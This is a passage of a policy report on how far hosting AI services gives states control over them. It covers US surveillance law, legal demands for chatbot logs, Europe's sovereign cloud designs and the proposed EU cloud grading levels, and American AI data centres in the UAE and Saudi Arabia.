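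Public documents don't make clear how Section 702 applies to a server in Frankfurt. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes the programme as surveillance carried out in the United States on people abroad, whereas the French Senate lists FISA among the laws that reach data in a provider's possession, whether or not the data are in the United States. The FISA court's orders are classified, at least at first. A cautious European customer should assume the broader reading, especially since Congress in 2024 extended the duty to assist with surveillance to many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, plausibly including operators of AI data centres.

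Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but this has changed little so far because existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire. The court can still hold a company in contempt for ignoring them. The Brennan Center dates the latest approval to 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. It also notes that Yahoo refused to comply during a similar gap in 2008 and lost in court. If Congress does nothing before March 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, a test that few European lawyers or engineers would meet.

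Congress may well renew the law. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that in November the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew it before the newly elected Congress takes over. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to do so through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want a warrant requirement first, but the main version of that reform concerns searches for Americans in the collected data. It would not protect a European whose messages the agencies collect.

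Europeans depend instead on Executive Order 14086, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and lets them complain to a review court. In 2025, the EU's General Court rejected Latombe's challenge to the data-transfer arrangement built on that order, and an appeal is pending. A later president could repeal the order. Chavez points out that a separate order, Executive Order 12333, also lets American agencies tap networks abroad without any provider's help.

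### Where a prompt can be read

Suppose the lawyer in Paris uses Bedrock to ask Fable 5.1 a question about a client. The question then exists in several places, and different parties can produce a readable copy.

| Where the question is | Readable there? | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The law firm's assistant and its records | Yes | The firm |
| The connection between the firm and AWS | No, it is encrypted on the way | Nobody, without the keys at either end |
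| The filters and the model, while they work | Yes, in the machine's memory | AWS, if it captured the question as it arrived |
| AWS's store of Fable 5.1 traffic, for up to 30 days | Yes, to AWS when it reviews flagged traffic | AWS |
| Anthropic | It does not receive this traffic | Nobody |

Anthropic would have nothing to hand over in response to a US legal demand, while AWS could be made to hand over a month of users' questions. If the questions are stored outside Europe, the authorities of the country where they are stored also gain a claim to them.

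Encryption helps most with stored files. If the law firm encrypts its archive of past conversations and keeps the keys, AWS can give an investigator only scrambled text. De Bilbao and David both relied on this argument before the French deputies. But the model cannot answer a scrambled question, so the service has to decrypt it at some point, even if the customer holds the keys. Confidential computing reduces the exposure of decrypted data during inference, but Chavez does not think it eliminates that exposure yet. He also notes that encryption generally does not hide metadata, such as who used the service and when.

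David also told the deputies that AWS uses technologies that prevent it from accessing customers' data. His assurance does not cover the store of Fable 5.1 traffic, which AWS set up after he spoke.

Zero retention means that the provider keeps no copy of a conversation after answering. If it then receives a warrant for past conversations, the provider has nothing to hand over, although the law firm may have its own copy. Zero retention doesn't rule out an order to capture future questions as they arrive. It also isn't available for every model, and most users of Fable 5.1 can't get it. Keeping conversations for safety reviews helps AI companies monitor dangerous use, but it also means they have those conversations when a court asks for them.

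### Demands for chatbot logs

Congress wrote these laws with email and file storage in mind, but investigators have started asking for chatbot conversations too. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed data from 132 accounts. That is very few for a service that then had about 300 million weekly users. Microsoft, which has a much older and broader business, receives over 55,000 law enforcement demands a year.

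In a case that became public in 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security obtained a warrant for the account used to enter two ChatGPT prompts. A man suspected of running child abuse websites had mentioned the prompts to an undercover agent. The prompts were harmless and investigators already had their text, but OpenAI's records were useful because they could help identify him.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and those that privacy laws might require it to delete, with no exception for Europeans. When European users asked whether this broke their data protection law, OpenAI said it was complying because the law required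 it to, and that it was challenging the order.

The order did not affect OpenAI's large business customers on its Enterprise plan, or customers with zero retention, for whom there was no log to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. For more than four months, a user in Lyon who pressed "delete" might not get the deletion OpenAI had promised, because of a dispute between two American companies. Judge Wang later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld this in January 2026.

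### Other states' demands

The EU, like the United States, lets authorities demand data wherever the data are stored. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applicable since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can order a cloud provider directly to produce or preserve evidence. Providers normally have ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Companies that offer the covered services in the EU must name an office or representative there to receive the orders, even if all their servers are outside the EU. For most orders to disclose content, a judge must approve and the suspected offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

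Britain and Australia have signed agreements under the CLOUD Act that remove American legal obstacles to their demanding data directly from American companies. By October 2024, two years after the British agreement took effect, UK authorities had sent American companies more than 20,000 demands under it, nearly all for live interception, according to the US Justice Department. American authorities had sent 63 in the other direction. Britain may not use the agreement to target Americans or people in the United States, but it has gained extensive access to its own residents' data on services that it neither hosts nor owns.

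Canada has made a similar demand without such an agreement. In 2024 Canadian police obtained an order against OVH, a French cloud company, for subscriber and account data linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. French officials warned OVH that answering directly would break a French law against giving such information to foreign authorities outside treaty channels. In September 2025 an Ontario judge still told OVH to comply, on the grounds that it did business in Canada, and OVH asked a higher court to review the decision. A French ministry that moves from AWS to OVH no longer has an American operator, but OVH is still subject to courts in other countries where it has customers.

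### What the logs give an overseer

A state that obtains chatbot logs can see what a model did for some users. Under a warrant, those users are people investigators already suspect, so their conversations are weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves in general. Surveillance under Section 702 can produce far more material, but it is meant for foreign intelligence, and a safety regulator has no general right to the results.

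The 20 million conversations in the New York Times case are closer to what a regulator would want. If ChatGPT did something in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of that size should contain about 200 examples. But private plaintiffs obtained these conversations through a copyright lawsuit. Even such a sample contains only what users happened to ask, so if nobody asked for help growing a pathogen, it cannot show how the model would have answered. A log can also be misleading unless it records which model replied, since Fable 5 passes some questions to Opus 4.8.

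Neither the CLOUD Act nor Section 702 authorizes officials to test a model with questions or make its developer retrain it. Under a separate power, the EU can demand documents from developers without seizing anyone's conversations.

For France, having the logs in Paris makes a modest difference. Police can seize the disks, but if AWS has encrypted them, they still need AWS to supply the keys. In a serious criminal case, a French judge can now use the e-Evidence Regulation to demand the same records from a covered provider even if the records are stored in Stockholm or Virginia. A regulator without criminal powers may gain more from local storage, because it can inspect the premises and question the staff. Local storage doesn't help the regulator if the customer has chosen zero retention to keep its questions away from American courts, because the operator then has no old conversations to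 show the regulator either.

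## Europe's sovereign clouds and the law proposed to grade them

In Europe, the best-known example of an American service failing a customer for political reasons involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025, the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies may not do business with people under such sanctions. In May, the press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email.

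Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to disconnect Khan, the court's prosecutor. According to Chavez, the company later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose service entirely. If those reports are right, the court disconnected Khan only to keep email for everyone else.

The sanctions applied to Khan as a customer and to Microsoft as an American company, so the location of his mailbox made no difference. The threat of American action can be enough, too. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut a Swiss bank, MBaer, off from the American financial system. The next day, MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

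Governments also worry about suppliers that act on their own initiative. SpaceX limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without an order from the US government. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI itself decided to shelve Stargate UK, a planned British data centre project.

### Four ways to build a sovereign cloud

Microsoft, Google and AWS sell several products in response to these fears. The products differ mainly in who owns the company that runs the machines and how much the machines depend on the supplier's network.

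AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 in the German state of Brandenburg. It owns the cloud through German subsidiaries and keeps it physically and logically separate from its global infrastructure. EU residents run it, and AWS plans to move to a staff made up only of EU citizens. AWS says the cloud can keep operating if it loses contact with the rest of the world, and that authorised European staff will have their own copy of the source code they need to maintain it.

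This arrangement protects well against a cut cable but less well against an order addressed to AWS, which owns the subsidiaries and can replace their managers. Stanford HAI judges that the arrangement gives operational autonomy but narrower legal protection than a cloud with a local owner.

Isolation also limits the choice of models. AWS offers Fable 5.1 in Paris only with global routing, which would defeat the purpose of an isolated cloud. To sell it in the isolated cloud in Brandenburg, AWS would need Anthropic's agreement to put a copy of the weights there, along with the filters and the smaller model that answers blocked questions. The European staff could then physically keep Fable 5.1 running after an American order to stop it, but they would be defying their parent company.

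Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud involves less separation. Microsoft owns and runs it in its existing European data centres and adds technical controls. Customers can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, which makes their stored data unreadable to the company. A feature called Data Guardian restricts administrative access to staff physically inside the EU. Controlling the keys protects customers if a supplier tries to read more of their data than it should, but not if it stops the service.

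Microsoft has promised to challenge any order to suspend its European operations. It also keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if a government forced Microsoft to stop. The partners would need engineers who know the code well enough to maintain it, and the US Commerce Department could decide that export controls apply to their use of it. Source code also doesn't include a model's weights, so a partner that restored Microsoft's cloud from the Swiss copy could run the cloud but not GPT-5.5, unless OpenAI or Microsoft had separately arranged for it to have the weights.

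Microsoft and AWS have each promised to contest suspension orders in court and to compensate customers whose data they disclose in breach of EU data protection law. Stanford HAI reads these promises as an admission that the technical controls leave the companies exposed to American law. A lawsuit would have been too slow to help in the June shutdown.

In October 2026, Didier Ongena, who leads Microsoft's public sector and sovereignty work, promoted the company's joint offer with the chipmaker Nvidia as a way for organisations to run AI with more control and choice. Both companies are American, so the partnership doesn't reduce the number of suppliers the US government can give orders to.

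A third design puts a local company in charge of American technology. In France, the defence and electronics group Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's. In Germany, the software company SAP owns Delos Cloud, which also runs Microsoft's software. These companies employ the staff and control administrative access. An American investigator should no longer be able to get a customer's files by serving an order on Google or Microsoft, because neither should be able to reach them.

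Stanford HAI describes this as a shield against CLOUD Act demands. It is a better shield than AWS's, but Thales does business in the United States, which could expose it to demands like the Canadian order against OVH.

Delos is also due to host OpenAI for Germany, which SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025 to bring OpenAI's models to the German public sector. The project is one of 18 that Stanford HAI found under the OpenAI for Countries programme by June 2026. Partner countries can adapt the models to local languages and uses, and sometimes customise them with local data, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. A German official could therefore question the Delos staff who run the service, but the staff would have to ask OpenAI why the model refuses a request.

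The fourth design is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the supplier's network or, in some cases, to the internet. Google installs its Distributed Cloud on the customer's premises or in another secure building, where cleared local staff run it. Google has offered its Gemini models on this system since 2025. It cannot turn such a system off remotely. It also cannot see what people ask the models, so it cannot look for misuse.

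Even so, the customer may not get a usable copy of the weights, since confidential computing can prevent the owner of the machines from reading them. Stanford HAI also reports doubts about how isolated some of these systems are. It cites a think tank's finding that many European defence agencies may still be vulnerable to a cutoff because they rely heavily on American cloud companies.

| Design | Who owns the operator | Who runs it | Who writes the updates | If American supply stops |
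|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS | EU residents employed by AWS's German subsidiaries | AWS | European staff maintain it from their copy of the code, if the parent lets them |
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft, with European oversight | Microsoft | Microsoft goes to court; partners may use the Swiss copy |
| S3NS, Bleu, Delos | French or German companies | Local staff | Google or Microsoft | It keeps running, but security fixes and new models stop |
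| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | The customer or a local partner, in most cases | Cleared local staff | Google; staff carry them in | It keeps running on the models already installed |

The last column is partly inference, since no government has yet tried to cut off any of these clouds.

### What the French label covers

S3NS and Bleu designed their services to meet France's highest standard for cloud security, the SecNumCloud label from the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. The current version keeps data under European law and has ownership rules as well as technical ones. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together.

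In early 2026 Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, wrote that the label protects against foreign data laws and against a supplier trying to switch the service off remotely, but does not remove a provider's dependence on foreign technology. If Europe lost access to American technology, its clouds would stop getting updates and become less secure over time. He thought this would affect far more than the French services built on American software, because no European provider controls everything it uses.

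An old version of a spreadsheet program is still useful, but a cloud that stops getting security fixes becomes dangerous within months. Without updates, a frontier model's answers stay as good as they were, but attackers and competitors get newer models, and nobody repairs its safeguards when someone finds a jailbreak. ANSSI's label doesn't address these problems because it certifies the security of a cloud service, not the conduct of a model that runs on it.

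### The Commission's case for ownership rules

On 3 June 2026, nine days before Lutnick's order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would grade cloud services across the EU. The act also aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, but the grading is the part most likely to change who can sell to European governments.

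The Commission starts by noting that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the market. The Commission warns that foreign laws can force these companies to hand over data, and that a foreign government or company could decide to interrupt their services.

It then explains why existing rules have not solved the problem. It says that stricter enforcement of data protection law improved contracts and added paperwork but did little to reduce dependence. Requiring data to stay in Europe met only some of the needs of public bodies. Work on an EU cybersecurity certificate for clouds, still unfinished, showed that a service can be technically secure and still be subject to a foreign government's authority. It also notes that the AI Act "does not cover aspects of sovereignty".

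The Commission therefore wants to regulate who owns the company that runs the servers. Chavez explains this choice by saying that Europe cannot change American law but can decide, without Washington's cooperation, which companies its governments buy from. When Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, presented the package, she said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

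### The four levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contain the criteria. Each "Union assurance level" includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-controlled provider | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards | Only from countries the Commission approves | Not allowed |
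| Servers | In the EU, unless the customer requires otherwise | In the EU | In the EU | In the EU |
| Staff | Technical support may come from abroad | In the EU | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None, but the service must meet current standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| Foreign software | No special rule | Remote interference blocked, code audits, a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development |
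| Who checks | The provider itself | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

Even level 1, the lowest, requires a provider to have a legal establishment in the EU. A foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that its home state does not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so this criterion could exclude Chinese clouds from level 1 but not American ones.

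Level 2 is where the Commission deals most directly with the kill switch. A provider under foreign control must show that it has legal, technical and organisational measures that achieve four things:

- The foreign owner does not use its control to restrict the service or the staff and equipment it needs.
- No foreign state or company can access customers' data.
- No foreign state or company can interrupt the service or make it worse.
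- The provider does not have to carry out foreign sanctions or embargoes, unless they are legitimate under EU or national law.

The provider must also keep a full list of the software components it uses. For foreign components, it must block remote features that someone could use to tamper with or disrupt the system, including during updates. It must have the source code of security-relevant components audited and plan how to switch to alternatives if the supplier fails or a foreign state imposes restrictions.

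Level 3 also requires European ownership, with one exception. The Commission may approve an "associated third country", whose companies can then apply if they also meet the four safeguards from level 2. The country must have an EU decision recognising its data protection as adequate, keep its own market open to European clouds, and give them equal access to public contracts. It must also have no measures that would let it force a cloud provider to degrade or disrupt service, or that would hinder the supply of state-of-the-art technology.

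Within two weeks of the proposal, the US government showed that it would have trouble meeting those last conditions. Chavez nevertheless argues that if it bound itself to the kind of rules he proposes, the Commission would have grounds to approve American providers. If the Commission still refused, he adds, the levels would look like industrial policy rather than a measure of sovereignty.

Level 4 covers software as well as ownership. The provider must show that no foreign state or company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance or future direction of the software's components. Effective control includes being able to influence which security problems get fixed and whether a component survives long term. A European company that runs Google's or Microsoft's cloud software would almost certainly fail.

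### Who would have to use them

The levels apply to what public bodies buy. Within a year of the law entering into force, and at least every two years after that, each member state would have to assess which public activities use cloud services and help preserve public order. The assessment would cover defence, policing, justice and border control, as well as sectors such as energy, health, transport and water. For each activity, the state would choose level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission could overrule a choice it thought too weak, and a body that had to change provider would have at most twelve months to do so.

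All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. An authority could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, for example if no recognised service met its needs or if compliance would cost disproportionately more. A hospital that needed a particular frontier model could try to claim the first exception, provided it had not written its tender so narrowly that only one product would fit.

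Private companies would have no general duty to use a graded cloud, although the Commission could later require assessments and protective measures in highly critical sectors. The Paris law firm could keep using Bedrock.

Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, estimate that about 70% of public sector activities would fall under level 1 and so avoid the closer risk assessment. They expect the law to preserve the status quo and want public bodies to be free to demand higher levels even where public order is not at stake. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, authorities won't know which level they need until the assessments are finished, and some may put off moving to the cloud. Member states may also choose different levels for the same kind of service.

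Under the proposal, only the member state where a provider has its main establishment could enforce the rules against it. That state's authorities could demand information, inspect premises, question staff and impose fines. If a company based in Luxembourg ran a data centre near Paris, the Luxembourg authority would be in charge. French officials who suspected a violation could ask it to investigate and would normally get an answer within two months. So even within the EU, hosting the servers would give a state no special authority.

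The Commission has already tried a form of grading on its own purchases. It introduced a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 alongside a tender for the EU institutions, and in April 2026 it awarded contracts worth €180 million to four providers. The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that questions about how the Commission had applied the framework led it to publish a clarification of its two sovereignty scores. Such disputes will be more serious once grades are used to decide who may bid to host a national health system's data.

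### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is not yet law, because the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to agree on a text. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. It reports that several European stakeholders support the proposal and that opposition comes mostly from outside the EU, where critics call it discriminatory.

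Members of the Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November. According to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026), they want greater European control over essential technologies and a stronger European industry. The Parliament may go further than the Commission. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that a telecoms association welcomed the general direction of the Parliament's draft but warned against extending the mandatory requirements to private operators of critical services.

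Even if lawmakers agreed quickly, the law would not take full effect for years. If it entered into force at the end of 2027, states would have until the end of 2028 to finish their assessments. Some ministries could stay with their current provider until late 2029, by which time they will be using models several generations newer than Fable 5.

### Would today's clouds qualify?

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud and Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud could probably reach level 1. Level 2 is harder to judge. If the requirement to prevent all foreign access to data is taken literally, no American-owned company can meet it, since Microsoft's legal director in France would not guarantee it under oath. But the provider has to demonstrate "necessary" measures, and an auditor might accept customer-held keys, European staff and a promise to go to court. The provider pays the auditor, although the fee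 must not depend on the result.

Chavez thinks the proposal threatens to shut American providers out of the middle levels, but Warso and Irion expect level 2 to leave room for sovereign clouds that involve the big American companies. Their view seems more likely to be right for data encrypted with the customer's own keys, because the provider can show that it has nothing readable to hand over. It is much less convincing for AI services, where the model has to process the question in plain text.

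S3NS, Bleu and Delos have a good claim to level 3 on ownership. The auditor would still have to look beyond the shareholders, because the evidence for this criterion includes influence on strategic decisions through commercial or financial links. S3NS's whole business depends on software supplied by Google, and the first auditors would have to decide whether this amounts to control.

### Does any criterion concern the model?

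The criteria in Annex II do not mention weights, post-training, a model's refusals or the quality of its answers. The only criterion that refers to AI directly applies from level 2 upwards and bars anyone from using data generated by using the service to train or fine-tune an AI system operated by a foreign state or a company established abroad. Warso and Irion point out that this does not explicitly cover all customer data, and does not stop a provider from training its own AI on such data within the EU.

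To check this criterion, auditors may ask for model cards, which are developers' documents describing a model's version and training sources. They may also ask for records showing that the provider builds, tests and releases its AI systems in the EU. Taken literally, the second request would be hard to meet with any American model. But these are suggested forms of evidence about where customers' data go, and they do not give the auditor a reason to query the model.

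Other criteria might apply to models indirectly, depending on how officials interpret three terms.

The most important term is "software", which may or may not include a model's weights. The annex takes its definition from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU cybersecurity law that defines software as the part of an electronic system that consists of computer code. Weights are numbers that code reads and multiplies. If they count as software, a level 2 or 3 service that offers GPT-5.5 would need a plan for replacing it, and a level 4 service could not offer it, because OpenAI controls its development. A level 4 service would need a model from a European developer such as Mistral, or an open-weight model that a European company could maintain by itself. If weights do not count, a provider could exclude foreign companies from every part of its cloud software and still run a model whose behaviour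 OpenAI determines.

The term "subcontractor" raises a similar problem. At level 3, subcontractors involved in providing the service must be European-owned, unless their home country has the Commission's approval. A developer that licenses its model to the cloud and contributes to the service might fall under this rule. But the definition at levels 3 and 4 refers to subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information, so a developer that hands over the weights and never sees a customer's question could argue that it is only a supplier.

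The third term is "degradation" of service quality, which an American-owned provider at level 2 has to prevent a foreign state or company from causing. A customer could reasonably call the filter Anthropic added after the June order degradation, because it diverts a larger number of harmless programming questions. Anthropic could answer that the filter was a safety improvement, and Annex II has no test for deciding who is right. The rule also applies only to providers under foreign control, so a European-owned provider that offers the same American model would not have to meet this requirement.

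The criteria address updates more than behaviour, but only as a route for sabotage. A provider must be able to block a remote feature that would tamper with or disrupt the system. An ordinary update that makes a model more likely to flatter its users, or less likely to discuss an election, works as the developer intended and doesn't disrupt the system. No criterion requires the developer to announce such a change, or the operator to test the new version before it goes live.

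The proposal does refer to the origin of models in a separate rule on tenders. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems must give some credit to bidders who use technology developed in the EU, including models. This credit must not decide the award, and Inside Global Tech notes that the explanatory recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

Of the five powers of oversight, the levels mainly address keeping a service running and preventing foreign governments from inspecting its use. They do little to help a European authority test a model or change its behaviour. The Commission can fairly reply that the AI Act is meant to do that, but a ministry could still buy a level 3 service and assume that somebody had checked the model, when the auditor had checked only the company and the cloud the model runs on.

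### American parts under European ownership

Critics of the proposal say that changing a cloud's owner is not enough, because a European-owned cloud may still run on American chips, software and models and depend on American updates and support. Chavez argues that the power to shut a cloud down lies with whoever supplies these inputs, while the power to demand its data depends on who can access that data. He considers ownership rules incomplete and possibly counterproductive, since Europe could spend years and billions of euros on them and end up with older technology.

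Chips are the clearest case, because Annex II expressly excludes hardware from the assessment. Warso and Irion object that hardware and software dependence are closely connected. Stanford HAI found that Nvidia was supporting AI data centres in 25 countries by June 2026 under its "AI factory" programme, and reports that sales labelled as sovereign AI bring in roughly $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Dependence on Nvidia also exposes countries to American export controls, which delayed the chips for Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

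The exclusion is practical, because hardly any service could qualify for level 4 if it required European AI chips. Chips that have already arrived would also keep working after an embargo until they broke, whereas an online service can disappear overnight. Over time, though, the cloud would be unable to expand or replace worn-out machines. The Commission relies on research and investment to address that problem. Another annex sets out eight "grand challenges", which include building AI servers with chips designed and manufactured in the EU and developing European frontier models.

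Whether a model would keep running after a cutoff depends, as it did in June, on who holds a usable copy of the weights. Possession of the weights is therefore at least as important as ownership of the cloud, but the four levels leave it out. A level 3 provider could meet every ownership rule and still rely on a model it has no right to run without the developer's permission.

Stanford HAI found the same pattern among smaller companies around the world that sell sovereign AI. Most build on foreign technology and use "sovereign" to mean a wider choice of suppliers. Its researchers recommend that governments accept this and seek more choice without losing access to the best models, for example by using open-source AI. This advice is sensible for a tax office, which could switch to a somewhat weaker model with little harm. It is harder to follow in cyber defence, where the gap between the best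 closed models and the open ones may determine whether an attack succeeds.

The objection therefore weakens the Commission's broader claim that nobody will have a kill switch more than it weakens the case for the ownership rules. European ownership would have helped Khan, since a European email provider has no general duty to enforce American sanctions. It would also make stored files harder for American investigators to get. But it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June if Anthropic still controlled access.

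## American AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The European Commission wants European companies to own the clouds that handle EU governments' most sensitive work. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have taken almost the opposite approach, using their land, energy and capital to attract American chips, cloud companies and models. The National (2026) reported that in May 2026 an Emirati speaker at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, said the UAE was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging.

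The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia plan to host some of the largest AI data centres outside the United States, but each has far fewer customers than the EU. This makes them a good test of how much influence hosting gives a country. If American developers give them a say over how models behave, the most likely reason is the servers or the money behind them.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

President Trump and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the plan was for 5 gigawatts of data centres on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, so American cloud companies could serve these people from there with little delay.

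The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati AI company G42 (2025) says it is building for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The report puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion.

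On 8 December 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that two buildings at the campus were complete. They will supply the first 200 megawatts, about 4% of the planned capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test equipment before it goes into service. There was no sign that any of the capacity was yet being used to answer users' questions.

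*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes how the partners divide the work. G42 reportedly owns and funds the campus, and its subsidiary Khazna probably designs and builds it. OpenAI and other American firms are expected to supply and run the models, software and cloud services. In the terms of the French example, the UAE is the host state, but the companies that operate the model answer to the United States.

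The Commerce Department said in 2025 that the campus's computing power was reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers, with identity checks on their customers. Emirati organisations can still use it by buying services from these providers. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the first phase will be big enough to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models.

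The published plans do not specify whether OpenAI will keep the weights of its frontier models on the campus. To run such a model there, OpenAI will have to load a copy of the weights onto the chips. It could instead run smaller models at the site and send harder questions abroad. Microsoft, which already runs servers inside G42's data centres, has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design that isolates the chips and any weights, so that a copy could be in Abu Dhabi without G42 being able to use it.

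### What each side has promised

The two governments and their companies have attached several sets of terms to these projects.

| Term | Whom it binds | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | The two companies | G42 obeys US export law, meets security standards and keeps Chinese entities out |
| US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, 2025 | Both governments, as a political commitment | Washington supports the campus; the UAE protects American technology and invests in the United States |
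| Chip approvals, November 2025 | G42, and Humain in Saudi Arabia | Chips in return for security measures and reporting |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Approved Emirati organisations | Physical security, cybersecurity and regular audits |
| Promise of continued supply, 2026 | The US government, as a political commitment | Chips keep coming while the UAE shows that it complies |
| US export rule, July 2026 | Exporters and the Emirati recipients | Listed recipients get chips without a licence |

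The first agreement followed Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, which gave Microsoft a minority stake and a board seat. The agreement's title, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is misleading because only the companies are parties, although both governments had input. The companies have not released the text. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so a dispute about machines in the UAE need not go before an Emirati court.

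That agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres. As of October 2025, Chavez had found no equivalent for Stargate UAE. The campus relies instead on the partnership between the U.S. and UAE governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes this partnership as a set of joint commitments with a working group to monitor them. According to the Straits Times report, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in exchange for American technology.

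In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chips equivalent to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors for G42, and the same amount for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Bloomberg Law's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The first batch had reached the UAE by May 2026.

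The security terms let the United States carry out inspections in the UAE. Al Otaiba explains in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that approved organisations submit to regular audits under the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 has developed a "common operating picture", which the UAE Embassy says gives American partners continuous, verifiable visibility of American chips in the country. Public descriptions of the system mention the chips but not what people ask the models. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* that in November 2026 the UAE joined nine other states, including the United States, Britain and India, in a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology.

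In return, Washington has made the UAE a promise that Europe does not have. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after a meeting of the working group in March 2026, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips", on condition of "demonstrable security compliance". Officials called the promise "ironclad". Chavez points out that it is not a law, but he thinks Washington would do itself some harm by breaking such a public promise without a good reason.

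The promise concerns chips, so it did not help Emirati users of Fable 5 when they and all other users lost access to the model in June. A host country can have a secure supply of processors and still lose access to the model it bought them to run.

The published terms do not let the UAE decide what a model refuses, approve updates or test new versions before release. The Emirati government can ask OpenAI for changes as a large customer, or regulate the service because it is offered in the UAE, but it could do both even if the servers were in Virginia. The terms may also narrow its choice of models. Chavez expected the chip licences to prohibit Chinese-origin technology, and some of the strongest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, are Chinese. If officials interpret "technology" to include models, the UAE could not use these chips to run the best-known alternatives to American models.

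### G42's deadline in April 2027

The July 2026 rule shows how much of this rests on American discretion. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out three groups that can receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
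- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027.

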